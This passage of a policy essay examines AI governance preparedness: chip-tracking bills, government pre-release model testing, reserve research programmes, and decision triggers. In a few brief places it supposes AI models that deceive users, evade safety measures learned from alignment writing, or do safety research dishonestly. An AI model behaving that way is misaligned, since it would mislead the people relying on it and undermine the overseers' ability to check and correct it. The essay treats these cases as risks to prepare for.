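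The work is also still small in scale. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device for sites with 100,000 or more AI chips, and a pilot on one rack can't show whether it would work at that size. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. That is a respectable number for a new field, but a small one for building something that can withstand the intelligence services of the United States and China.

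### The chip bills in Congress

The United States is closer to requiring location checks than to requiring any of the other tools. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version. Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* on 18 November that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December.

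The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Commerce could choose a location signal, periodic inspections, or signed statements from companies, and any one of these would be enough. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler who knew when inspectors were coming could move the chips first. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming at short notice, and Commerce could require the same in its rules.

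The bill also requires Commerce to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", so a tool finished a month later might not count. Work done before the law passes could therefore affect what the law can require, which is a good reason to fund the tools before anyone is sure they want them.

Even a strict version would provide only part of what a slowdown needs. It would help inspectors find exported chips, but it wouldn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, and it wouldn't show what any chip was computing.

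### Why the starting date matters

A feature that manufacturers must build into new chips spreads only as fast as people buy them. If every new chip carries it from today, and the total stock of computing power doubles every *d* years, the share of the stock that has the feature after *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*).

If the stock of chips doubles every year and every new chip has a given hardware feature, the feature covers 50% of the stock after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. These figures ignore old chips wearing out, which would raise the share somewhat. Chip purchases can speed up or stall, so it is safer to try several growth rates than to rely on one.

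| Stock doubles every | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Uncovered stock if the start slips by a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 94% | 98% | 4 times as large |
| 9 months | 60% | 84% | 94% | 2.5 times as large |
| 12 months | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 2 times as large |
| 24 months | 29% | 50% | 65% | 1.4 times as large |

Delay does harm even when fast growth lets coverage catch up quickly, as the last column shows. Chips sold before the start date still lack the feature, and the faster the stock is growing, the more of these chips each extra year of delay adds.

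The quantity of uncovered chips can matter more than their share. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, describes agreements built on a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. A country whose uncovered chips together exceed that computing power could use them to break the agreement, even if they are only 2% of the world's stock.

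The Chip Security Act would do worse than the table suggests if Commerce chose a mechanism that needed new hardware. If the Act passes this month, Commerce takes the full year, half of all new chips go abroad, and the world's stock of chips doubles every year, the mechanism would cover 37.5% of that stock three years from now. A software update could cover a much larger share because it could also reach older chips.

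This arithmetic also explains why Cankaya prefers equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres. New AI chips take years to develop, while the draft aims for equipment built from parts already in production that can be installed in weeks or months. This shortens the lead time, *L*. But someone has to do the research first. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concludes that near-term research and policy work can lower both the cost of later agreements and the security worries they raise. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya concedes that being able to verify a slowdown probably won't make governments want one. The research would be useful if leaders came to agree that the danger was extreme and had little time to act.

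One drawback of investing early is that features built into hardware are hard to remove. Even if Congress repeals a mandate, chips already sold will keep their licensing circuits, and whoever holds the signing key will keep some power over them. It is just as hard to add the feature to chips sold without it. Research, pilots and removable network taps avoid most of this problem and have far smaller sunk costs than a mandate for every new chip. A cautious government could fund them now and mandate location checks, but wait for stronger evidence of danger before making licensing compulsory.

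### Lost sales, surveillance and rival suppliers

The chip industry's main complaint is that tracking will reduce its exports. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), the former congressman Todd Tiahrt asks Congress to leave the chip provisions out of the defence bill for the industry's sake. But three companies that develop tracking technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in writing that better verification would speed up export approvals and lead to larger contracts, according to a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026).

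The three companies acknowledge that they would profit from the law, but their argument makes sense for some sales. In March the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China. After cases like that, an official may refuse an honest buyer in a third country because the chips could end up in China. A location check would make approval easier, but it wouldn't win back a customer who dislikes being tracked.

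Surveillance is a more serious objection to some tools than to others. A location signal shows the US government that a German bank's chips are in Frankfurt, which it could probably have learned from the sales records. A licence would let the same government switch the chips off, and foreign buyers who remember the order against Fable 5 have reason to think it might. Designers could reduce the danger by publishing the code, limiting what the chip transmits, and requiring two governments to sign before a licence can be withdrawn, though requiring a second signature would also make the licence slower to use in an emergency.

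Buyers who object strongly enough may turn to manufacturers outside the rule, including Chinese ones. If those manufacturers supply a share *m* of new computing power, long-run coverage can't exceed 1 − *m*, so a mandate that pushed their share from 10% to 30% would lower the maximum coverage from 90% to 70%. An agreement that also bound Chinese manufacturers would prevent this. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think verification could widen what the two countries can agree on, but a mandate passed by Congress alone binds only one side. Network taps work with any manufacturer's chips, so a country could develop them without giving its customers a reason to switch manufacturers.

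## Experts on call and access to models agreed in advance

Location checks and network taps can show inspectors where a company's chips are and perhaps what kind of work they are doing, but not whether the finished model could help someone write a computer worm or grow a pathogen. Specialists have to test the model to find that out, preferably before it is released to the public. In an emergency, officials also need people who can tell them within hours what the results mean.

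### What takes longer than a crisis allows

Suppose a company tells a minister on a Friday night that its newest model behaved alarmingly in an internal test, and the minister wants independent experts to examine it. Some of the best experts work at universities and have no security clearance, which commonly takes months to get. The company's lawyers want to know who may see the results, who is liable if a copy leaks, and whether the testers may publish. Both sides also need a secure way to exchange files.

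The lawyers' questions are reasonable, because testers looking for a model's worst abilities need more access than ordinary customers get. Developers frequently give CAISI, the US testing body, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Losing a copy of such a model could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

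The US government already has classified intelligence, weapons scientists and secure computers. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a review of OpenAI's proposed federal rules, finds that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use them for testing models don't exist in usable form. Khan thinks getting intelligence to the right people may be harder than gathering it.

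Working relationships probably take the longest to build, and emergency funding cannot create them in a few days. An engineer who has tested a company's models for a year knows whom to call and which odd results are only bugs, and the company has learned whether that engineer can keep a secret.

### Whom a government could call

Permanent testing staff are the most useful reserve because they know the current models and can start at once, but they are hard to hire. *Radical Optionality* points out that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Successive British governments have made recruiting researchers from frontier laboratories a performance target for AISI, the UK testing body.

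The same essay suggests a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the US government could call in during an emergency. As an invented example, suppose the government pays 50 specialists $20,000 a year each for ten days of training and exercises. That would cost $1 million a year, compared with $12.5 million to employ them full time at $250,000 each. The reserve is cheap because its members have other jobs, which also keep their knowledge up to date.

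Reservists who work at frontier laboratories would have a conflict of interest, though. Khan counts roughly five such laboratories in the United States, so these reservists would always be judging either their employer or a competitor. A credible corps would have to rely mainly on academics, independent evaluators such as METR, and former laboratory staff who no longer own shares. The law is also an obstacle, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and state governments but not from ordinary companies. *Radical Optionality* proposes changing the Act.

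Even an expert's past employment can cause trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed the AI researcher Collin Burns as head of CAISI after four days. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people attributed his removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. If experts expect that treatment, fewer will join a reserve.

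The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research centre that the Commerce Department would fund and an outside organisation would run. Such centres can usually pay more than the civil service, but a new laboratory would take years to build.

Standing scientific panels cost much less. President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). But a panel that spends months writing a report isn't set up to answer a minister's question the same day.

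### How Britain calls up its scientists

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) exists to provide scientific advice quickly. It has no permanent members. When ministers and officials meeting in COBR, the government's crisis committee, ask for scientific advice, the government's chief scientific adviser convenes SAGE, usually chairs it, and picks participants from government, universities and industry to suit the emergency. In 2011, SAGE advised on the danger to British citizens in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident. In 2020, it drew on epidemiologists and behavioural scientists to advise on COVID-19.

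Outside academics have generally taken part without a fee while their universities kept paying their salaries. That is tolerable in a two-week emergency, but during Covid-19 SAGE met more than 100 times in about two years, and many participants were in effect doing a second, unpaid job. The official Covid-19 inquiry later recommended recruiting experts openly, because a chair who has to find people quickly tends to pick those the government already knows.

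SAGE could start quickly partly because some of its experts were already working together. The government had long kept a group of disease modellers for influenza pandemics and switched them to the new virus. An AI version would need a similar core of people who meet between emergencies.

It would also need a company's permission, which SAGE's epidemiologists mostly did not. A modeller can study an epidemic using case counts from hospitals, but much of the evidence about a new AI model is inside the company that built it. A government copying SAGE should therefore choose perhaps 30 people in advance, get them security clearance, have them sign confidentiality terms that the companies accept, and pay them for regular exercises.

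### What the companies have agreed to

CAISI made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover testing models before and after release, including in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased.

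The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, then its parent department. AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

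These tests concentrate on dangers to national security, such as hacking, and don't cover everything a model might do wrong. In a Commons debate in May, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's work had not prevented Grok, xAI's model, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. AISI can report what it finds to a company, but neither it nor CAISI has the power to stop a release. A company can also legally refuse to let either of them test a model.

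Testers can still examine a model once it is public, even if its developer refused them access before release. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, the month of its release. Khanna quotes their finding that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. If a model's weights can be downloaded, such a finding may come too late for anyone to withdraw the model.

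Agreements with American companies give testers some indirect warning about open models. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, testers who see a closed model a month before its release get five to eight months' notice of the cyber capabilities that anyone will be able to download.

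### The 30-day window in the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to make early access to AI models more regular. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government and the developer choose together.

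The 30 days therefore end when a few selected organisations get the model, and the public may wait longer. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

A month is long enough to run existing tests but often too short to invent new ones. AISI's experts, for example, needed five months to build Zero Energy. A longer window also means that testers must handle more models at once. If companies submit *N* models a year and testers have access to each for *w* days, the average number under test is *Nw*/365. With a hypothetical 30 submissions a year, that is about 1.2 models for a 14-day window, 2.5 for 30 days and 7.4 for 90. A longer window therefore allows more work on each model only if there are enough testers to cover the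 overlap.

The order has two important gaps. The NSA's threshold depends on cyber ability, so it might not cover a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking. The 30-day access period depends on a planned release, so it never starts if a company keeps its strongest model for internal research. The company may still ask the government to assess such a model, but the model could speed up AI research a great deal before any government tester saw it.

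Companies also can't rely on the order itself to protect their secrets. It calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but states that it creates no legal right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer would need a separate signed agreement to sue over leaked secrets.

Outsiders know little about how this works in practice. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not published the August framework or disclosed the testing metrics or a starting date. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit, which *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) connects with fears that secrecy could hide corruption. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published cyber test would be easier to train for, but that doesn't explain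 withholding the starting date.

It is also unclear whom a company should call. NIST describes CAISI as industry's primary contact in government, while the order gives the decision on coverage to the NSA. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might get test results to decision-makers faster, but critics quoted by ABC News fear that politics could alter or mute the findings. CAISI has already stopped publishing its research.

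Britain also plans to make AISI, its AI testing body, part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a minister said in remarks that Computer Weekly reported in July.

### Does AISI have ten times the money?

*Radical Optionality* (April 2026) says that AISI has about ten times as much funding as CAISI. More recently, ABC News reported that CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million (£60 million), so "ten times" was a little high but close enough.

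The ratio of AISI's budget to CAISI's may soon be higher. In October the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Assuming that comes on top of the $80 million and CAISI's budget doesn't change, the ratio would rise to about 13 if the government spreads the money over three years, or 11 over five.

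| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Announced addition | | $161 million |
| Technical staff | At most about 40 on this budget (estimate) | More than 100 |
| Models or evaluations completed | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by spring 2026 |

The CAISI staff figure assumes that each person costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, and that no money is spent on computing, so the actual number of salaried technical staff is probably lower. Experts lent by other agencies would not count against the limit. The last row doesn't show that CAISI is more efficient, because one model can go through several evaluations and a brief test counts the same as a long one.

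Both budgets are small compared with the stakes. The hypothetical standby office in the earlier decision tree cost $2 billion over ten years, twenty times what CAISI would receive in that time.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary access is the cheaper option and much the quicker one to arrange. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorses a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which laboratories would show CAISI significantly more capable models a few weeks before release. This would need no new law. Companies also have their own reasons to take part, as Just Security notes of voluntary regulation in general. A laboratory gets free testing by people with access to classified intelligence, and may hope that cooperating will prevent stricter rules.

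The weakness of these agreements is that a company can withdraw when access matters most. Suppose companies release 100 models, four of them dangerous, and refuse access to only two. Testers see 98% of the models, but if both refusals involve dangerous models, they see only half of the dangerous ones. A company might refuse because it expects a bad result, or because a rival is about to release something similar. The record so far is more encouraging, since Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments. But one cautious company's choice in 2026 is weak evidence of what a different company would do if it were losing a race.

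Even if developers must give access to their models, the government still needs experts to test them. OpenAI's proposed federal rules would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release, but CAISI couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. With $10 million a year, CAISI might miss many deadlines when several laboratories release models in the same month. A lack of expertise would do even more harm if the government had the power to block releases, as Amodei favours, because a poor test could keep a safe model off the market.

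The James Madison Institute objects to compulsion mainly because it expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool for whoever holds office next. The export-control order against Anthropic in June gives that fear some support, but it also shows that relying on voluntary agreements doesn't prevent the problem. The Center for American Progress argues that the order now works as an implicit threat behind every "voluntary" request. Stratfor reports that when OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 in June, it said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. A company that cooperates out of fear has little reason to volunteer anything the government didn't ask for.

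A government can combine voluntary agreements with a legal duty to provide access. The agreements can cover routine testing, during which the testers gain experience and the laboratories learn to trust them. A short law could require access only when a company refuses an agreement or ends one, with a fixed time limit and a right of appeal. The duty should also cover powerful models that a company uses only internally. *Radical Optionality* proposes that Congress begin by writing CAISI into law with a larger budget and a wider mandate. That seems the right order, since the power to demand a model is of little use to an agency without enough people to test it.

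## Research kept ready to scale up

If a tester discovers that a new model deceives its users, an official can order it offline, but making it safe to switch back on takes research. If nobody has worked on the problem before, people hired with emergency funding will have to start from scratch. A small research programme can prevent this by building knowledge and keeping experienced people. Its yearly budget is the premium for a real option, and exercising the option means expanding the programme fast when forecasts change or a danger appears.

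### A vaccine designed in a day

The clearest precedent comes from Covid-19. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine works best if it exposes the immune system to the earlier shape, which is unstable. Before 2020, researchers found that they could hold the spike in that shape by replacing two of its building blocks with proline, a rigid amino acid. This worked for the viruses that cause SARS and MERS and for a third human coronavirus.

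In *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (2020), Corbett, Edwards and colleagues describe how they had studied MERS as a stand-in for its whole group of viruses. They had already made a messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine that gives cells instructions for making the stabilised MERS spike protein, and it had protected mice from a lethal infection.

Scientists released the new virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020. Within 24 hours the team had made the same two substitutions on a computer, without a new experiment to check them. Production for human trials began within five days, and the first trial started on 16 March, 66 days after the sequence came out. Producing a conventional protein vaccine for trials typically takes more than a year.

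The earlier funding was about 1% of what the US government eventually spent on mRNA covid-19 vaccines. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, traced $337 million of directly related US public money between 1985 and 2019. It supported work on the spike protein's structure, on the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, on mRNA that doesn't provoke severe inflammation, and on early vaccines for other diseases, such as Zika. After the pandemic began, the government spent another $2.2 billion on trials and $29.2 billion on doses.

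Most of the delay remained despite the earlier research. US regulators authorised the first two mRNA vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and human trials and review took about nine of those months. Countries also had to build manufacturing capacity.

The $337 million understates the premium. It leaves out other governments' money and 603 indirectly related US grants worth $5.9 billion. It also relies on hindsight, because a funder in 2010 couldn't have known that a coronavirus would cause the next pandemic. Corbett and colleagues count 24 other virus families that infect humans. Spending $337 million on each of the 25 families, with no shared technology, would have cost $8.4 billion. That rough total is still only about a quarter of what the US government spent on mRNA vaccines for this one virus.

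### How a small field shortens the lead time

AI safety research tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they don't. One limit on how fast it can grow is the number of experienced people who can train others. Suppose each of them can train one newcomer a year, so that the field can at most double annually. Growing from *n* researchers to *N* then takes

log₂(*N*/*n*) years.

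A field that doubles every year needs five years to grow from 10 people to 320, but only two to grow from 80. Keeping 80 people at work instead of 10 cuts three years from the lead time. Cutting each further year takes twice as many additional people as the last, so the premium rises steeply.

Experienced people are useful only if they have worked on the right problem, and expert opinion about which problem that is can reverse. Watney writes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that two or three years ago, the consensus was to include alignment research in the text that models learn from, so that they would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because it can teach models to evade the safety measures it describes. Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, suggests chartering two or three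 organisations with the same mission but different ideas about how to achieve it.

The differences between lines of research matter as much as the number of lines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder supports four lines and each has a 30% chance of working on future models. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But suppose all four depend on models writing out their reasoning honestly. There is a 60% chance that models will do this, and if they do, each line independently has a 50% chance of working. Each line still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 56%. Replacing one of the four with an equally promising line that doesn't depend on honest reasoning raises it to 67%.

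### Tests built before the ability exists

A test of a dangerous ability is most useful if researchers finish it while models still fail it. From late 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who then led technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), ran a call for tests of AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. Nobody knew how quickly agents would improve. She told applicants to make their tasks far more realistic and difficult than existing ones, and warned that tasks they thought were hard enough probably weren't. The call led to $25 million in grants, she said in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

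AISI's Zero Energy network was breached on the first attempt, which suggests that Cotra's advice was right. She concedes that a sceptic could say she should have spent less effort on one narrow call for proposals and funded twice as much work across ten areas. That would have been a better use of money if progress on agents had stalled, but it didn't, and people now need hard tests more than they did in 2023.

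### Putting AI systems to work on safety

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems more and more in their own safety work. Cotra calls the period when AI begins to automate AI research "crunch time", and thinks the companies should then redirect much of that AI labour to safety. If the plan fails, she thinks the most likely reason is that they won't do this. None had said what share it would redirect, and each will be under great pressure from competitors. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 skilled workers might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety. She would rather see the share rise on a schedule, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes.

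Anthropic has since shown that a company can move people quickly. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it is also moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models' abilities to alignment and related work. A reassignment already under way is better evidence than a plan, but it doesn't create a standing reserve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to "formalize over time", so for now it could move the staff back.

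A late switch to safety research also uses up a company's lead over its rivals. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it matters. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous" and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary.

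Whether a month could be enough depends on how much AI speeds up the whole process. A month of research at 30 times the speed is worth two and a half years, but only if experiments and checking speed up as well. Cotra points out that hard theoretical problems need several insights in sequence, so a hundred AI systems working in parallel won't solve them a hundred times faster.

If AI will soon do three years of human work in a month, starting that work now saves only a month. Cotra therefore favours preparations that take a long time and that AI can't easily speed up, such as building physical infrastructure and making the public familiar with an idea. Methods for checking whether an AI system is doing safety research honestly are also worth funding now, because people need them before they can rely on the system's answers.

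### Reserved computing power and money

Outside researchers may not be able to buy AI labour at crunch time, because companies might keep their best models for themselves or the price of computing might rise sharply. Cotra suggests that a funder could own AI chips, rent them out in normal times and take them back for safety work in an emergency. The funder would still need agreements to run the latest models on them. A simpler option would be to hold shares in Nvidia or other AI companies, which might rise along with the price of computing. She offered these as possibilities, not as her employer's policy.

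If a fraction *s* of a reserve is in assets that track the price of computing, and that price is multiplied by *g*, the reserve can buy

(1 − *s* + *sg*)/*g*

times as much computing as before. After a fivefold price rise, a reserve held entirely in cash buys 20% as much, while one held half in such assets buys 60%. If the price halves instead, the cash reserve buys twice as much and the mixed one only 1.5 times. Shares are an imperfect hedge, because they can fall while computing becomes more expensive. They also give a safety funder a financial interest in the AI boom, and they can't make a company sell access to its best model.

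Money in reserve is of little use if the funder takes months to spend it. Cotra said that at Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually proposed a grant and had to persuade two to four layers of managers. Nobody would want a junior employee to decide on a billion-dollar programme that way, but she didn't know what process should replace it. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine a donor hesitating for a long time because they feared spending $10 billion on a false alarm.

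Open Philanthropy has moved fast before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable foundation left hundreds of people without grants they had been promised. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call, and Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks. She couldn't look deeply into any of them, but she had worked there for six years, about four of them on AI research, and many applicants had projects ready to fund. A fast procedure would again need experienced staff and ready projects, so a funder could keep a list of projects it has already reviewed and name the staff who may approve them. Watney expects a shortage of people with good judgement, not of money.

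### When a pilot is worth its cost

Tewari's model of companies adopting AI shows what a small programme has to achieve. In his illustrative numbers, a pilot costs 0.12 and raises the firm's capability from 0.8 to 1.2. Full deployment costs 2 and earns the firm's capability multiplied by *M*, the quality of the AI available at the time, which is 1 today.

| Later quality *M* | Without the pilot | With the pilot |
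|---|---|---|
| Below 1.67 | Does not deploy | Does not deploy, and has lost 0.12 |
| 1.67 to 2.5 | Does not deploy | Deploys |
| Above 2.5 | Deploys | Deploys and earns 0.4*M* more |

The pilot is worthwhile only in the last two rows, where it changes what the firm can do or how much it gains. If the firm expects *M* to average 1.8, the pilot is worth 0.117 and waiting is worth 0.014. If it expects an average of 1.4, the pilot is worth −0.103 and waiting is worth almost nothing.

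Research often fails to produce the knowledge it was meant to, but Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, assumes that a pilot always succeeds. On his figures for an average of 1.8, the learning is worth 0.223 before costs, so the pilot is better than waiting only if its chance of success is at least 54% (0.12/0.223). At an average of 2.4, a 17% chance is enough. Research that is unlikely to succeed can therefore be worth funding if its results would be valuable enough later.

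Lessons from a pilot must also remain useful when the model changes. An impressive demonstration on one product may add almost nothing to the capacity to act later, while a good method of measuring errors can carry over to the next product. The two-proline change carried over from MERS to Covid-19 but would have been much less useful against a new influenza.

Keeping a programme small is sometimes too cautious. If a system installed today can capture 80% of later improvements, Tewari's firm does better by deploying immediately, which yields a value of 0.358. By the same reasoning, a funder who is confident that findings about today's models will apply to future ones should expand the research now.

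### Pilots that never end

Pilots usually fail by continuing without anyone deciding to expand or close them. Tewari warns that such a pilot becomes a recurring cost, and that outsiders who see a long list of pilots can't tell whether a firm is building capability or avoiding a decision. Research grants can drift in the same way. Cotra said that from 2015 to 2022 most of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about the problem. She wanted to be able to explain why the funder still supported interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, after four years without much success. Others thought that working out such explanations would take a lot of time and that the funder would still end up spreading its money around.

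Tewari asks for one observable condition that would lead a funder to expand a pilot and another that would lead the funder to abandon it. A funder can set these limits without a complete theory of AI safety. For interpretability, a funder might promise ten times the budget if a method finds deliberately hidden flaws in models its inventors have never seen, and end the grant if the method fails on two successive generations of models.

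Repeated failure on a test like this is evidence that a line of research is not promising. Suppose the research is equally likely to be promising or hopeless, and that promising research has a 25% chance of passing each year while hopeless research never passes. After five years without a pass, the chance that it is promising has fallen from 50% to 19%, and the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

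Five years without an emergency don't show whether the research is working. The coronavirus spike research grew out of decades of work on another virus, RSV, after a vaccine against it failed in 1966. Scientists identified the crucial shape of the RSV protein only in 2013. A funder that closed every programme whose emergency hadn't arrived within five years would have lost the coronavirus work as well. However, it could reasonably have closed that work if the proline change had failed on every virus except MERS.

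## Deciding in advance when to act

A funder who promises to expand a research grant once a method passes a certain test has set a trigger. A government that might order a company to withdraw an AI model needs one too, and its mistakes do more harm. If it acts on every alarm, it will shut down useful systems needlessly, but if it waits for proof, it may not act until after a disaster. A trigger is easier to agree on before an emergency, while nobody knows which company the decision will hurt.

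### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given everything known when the decision is due. As in the standby office example, *B* is the loss that a justified action avoids and *C* is the cost of a needless one. On average, acting gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

With *B* at 80 and *C* at 50, the threshold is 50/130, or about 38%. The government should therefore sometimes act when it thinks the danger is probably not real. Milder actions have lower thresholds. If moving users to an older version of the model would avoid a loss of 30 if the danger is real and cause a loss of only 2 if it is not, the move is worth making at any probability above about 6%.

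The formula also shows how accurate an alarm has to be. Suppose one suspicious case in ten is dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 90% of the dangerous ones. The alarm raises *p* above 38% only if it sounds in fewer than 16% of the harmless cases. If only one case in a hundred is dangerous, that limit falls to about 1.5%.

So far the choice has been now or never. Suppose instead that the government will learn the truth next week, and that acting then would still achieve a share *h* of *B*. Waiting is worth *phB*, because the government acts only if the danger is real. Acting now is better when

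*p* > *C*/(*C* + (1 − *h*)*B*).

| Share of the benefit left after waiting (*h*) | Probability needed to act now |
|---|---|
| 90% | 86% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 25% | 45% |
| None | 38% |

The prospect of learning more raises the threshold for acting, even if the information might not arrive in time. With *h* at 90% and an even chance of learning the truth in time, the threshold is 76%. It falls back towards 38% as the time left to act runs out. The same evidence can therefore justify waiting on Monday and acting on Thursday, though few written triggers allow for this.

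### Measurements, experts and politicians

Someone still has to judge whether *p* has passed the threshold. An automatic trigger replaces that judgement with a measurement specified in advance. Strict terms produce few false alarms, and there is no decision left to lobby over when the time comes to act. But interested parties can lobby over the terms in advance or influence the measurement later, and the trigger misses any danger that its designers didn't foresee.

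Experts can use evidence that nobody thought to write into a rule. They can also be slow, especially when they worry about the effects of their own announcement. The World Health Organization's emergency committee considered an Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo three times without recommending that WHO declare an international emergency, partly for fear that other countries would restrict travel and trade. WHO declared one in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began, whereas it took a month to declare one for Covid-19.

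Political discretion can be the fastest approach, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed, and it can respond to any kind of danger. It is also the easiest to abuse, especially without a published standard, and politicians may do nothing even when the signal is clear.

### The pandemic bonds

After donors were slow to raise money during the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa, the World Bank tried an automatic trigger. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had a cash window, which paid out when a steering body of donors approved a request, and an insurance window, which paid out when an outbreak met fixed conditions. The insurance came from investors in bonds and swaps, who collected premiums from donor countries and lost money if an outbreak was bad enough.

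The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in the countries that borrow from the Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an independent firm, AIR Worldwide

The Ebola terms also required 20 deaths in a second country, so the insurance paid nothing for the 2018–20 outbreak in eastern Congo. The outbreak killed more than 2,200 people, about nine times the 250 required, but Uganda, the only other country it reached, had only a handful of cases. By keeping the virus from spreading across the border, health workers also prevented a payout. The cash window, which relied on human judgement, gave $50 million for this outbreak in 2019, after giving $11.4 million for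 a smaller one in Congo the year before.

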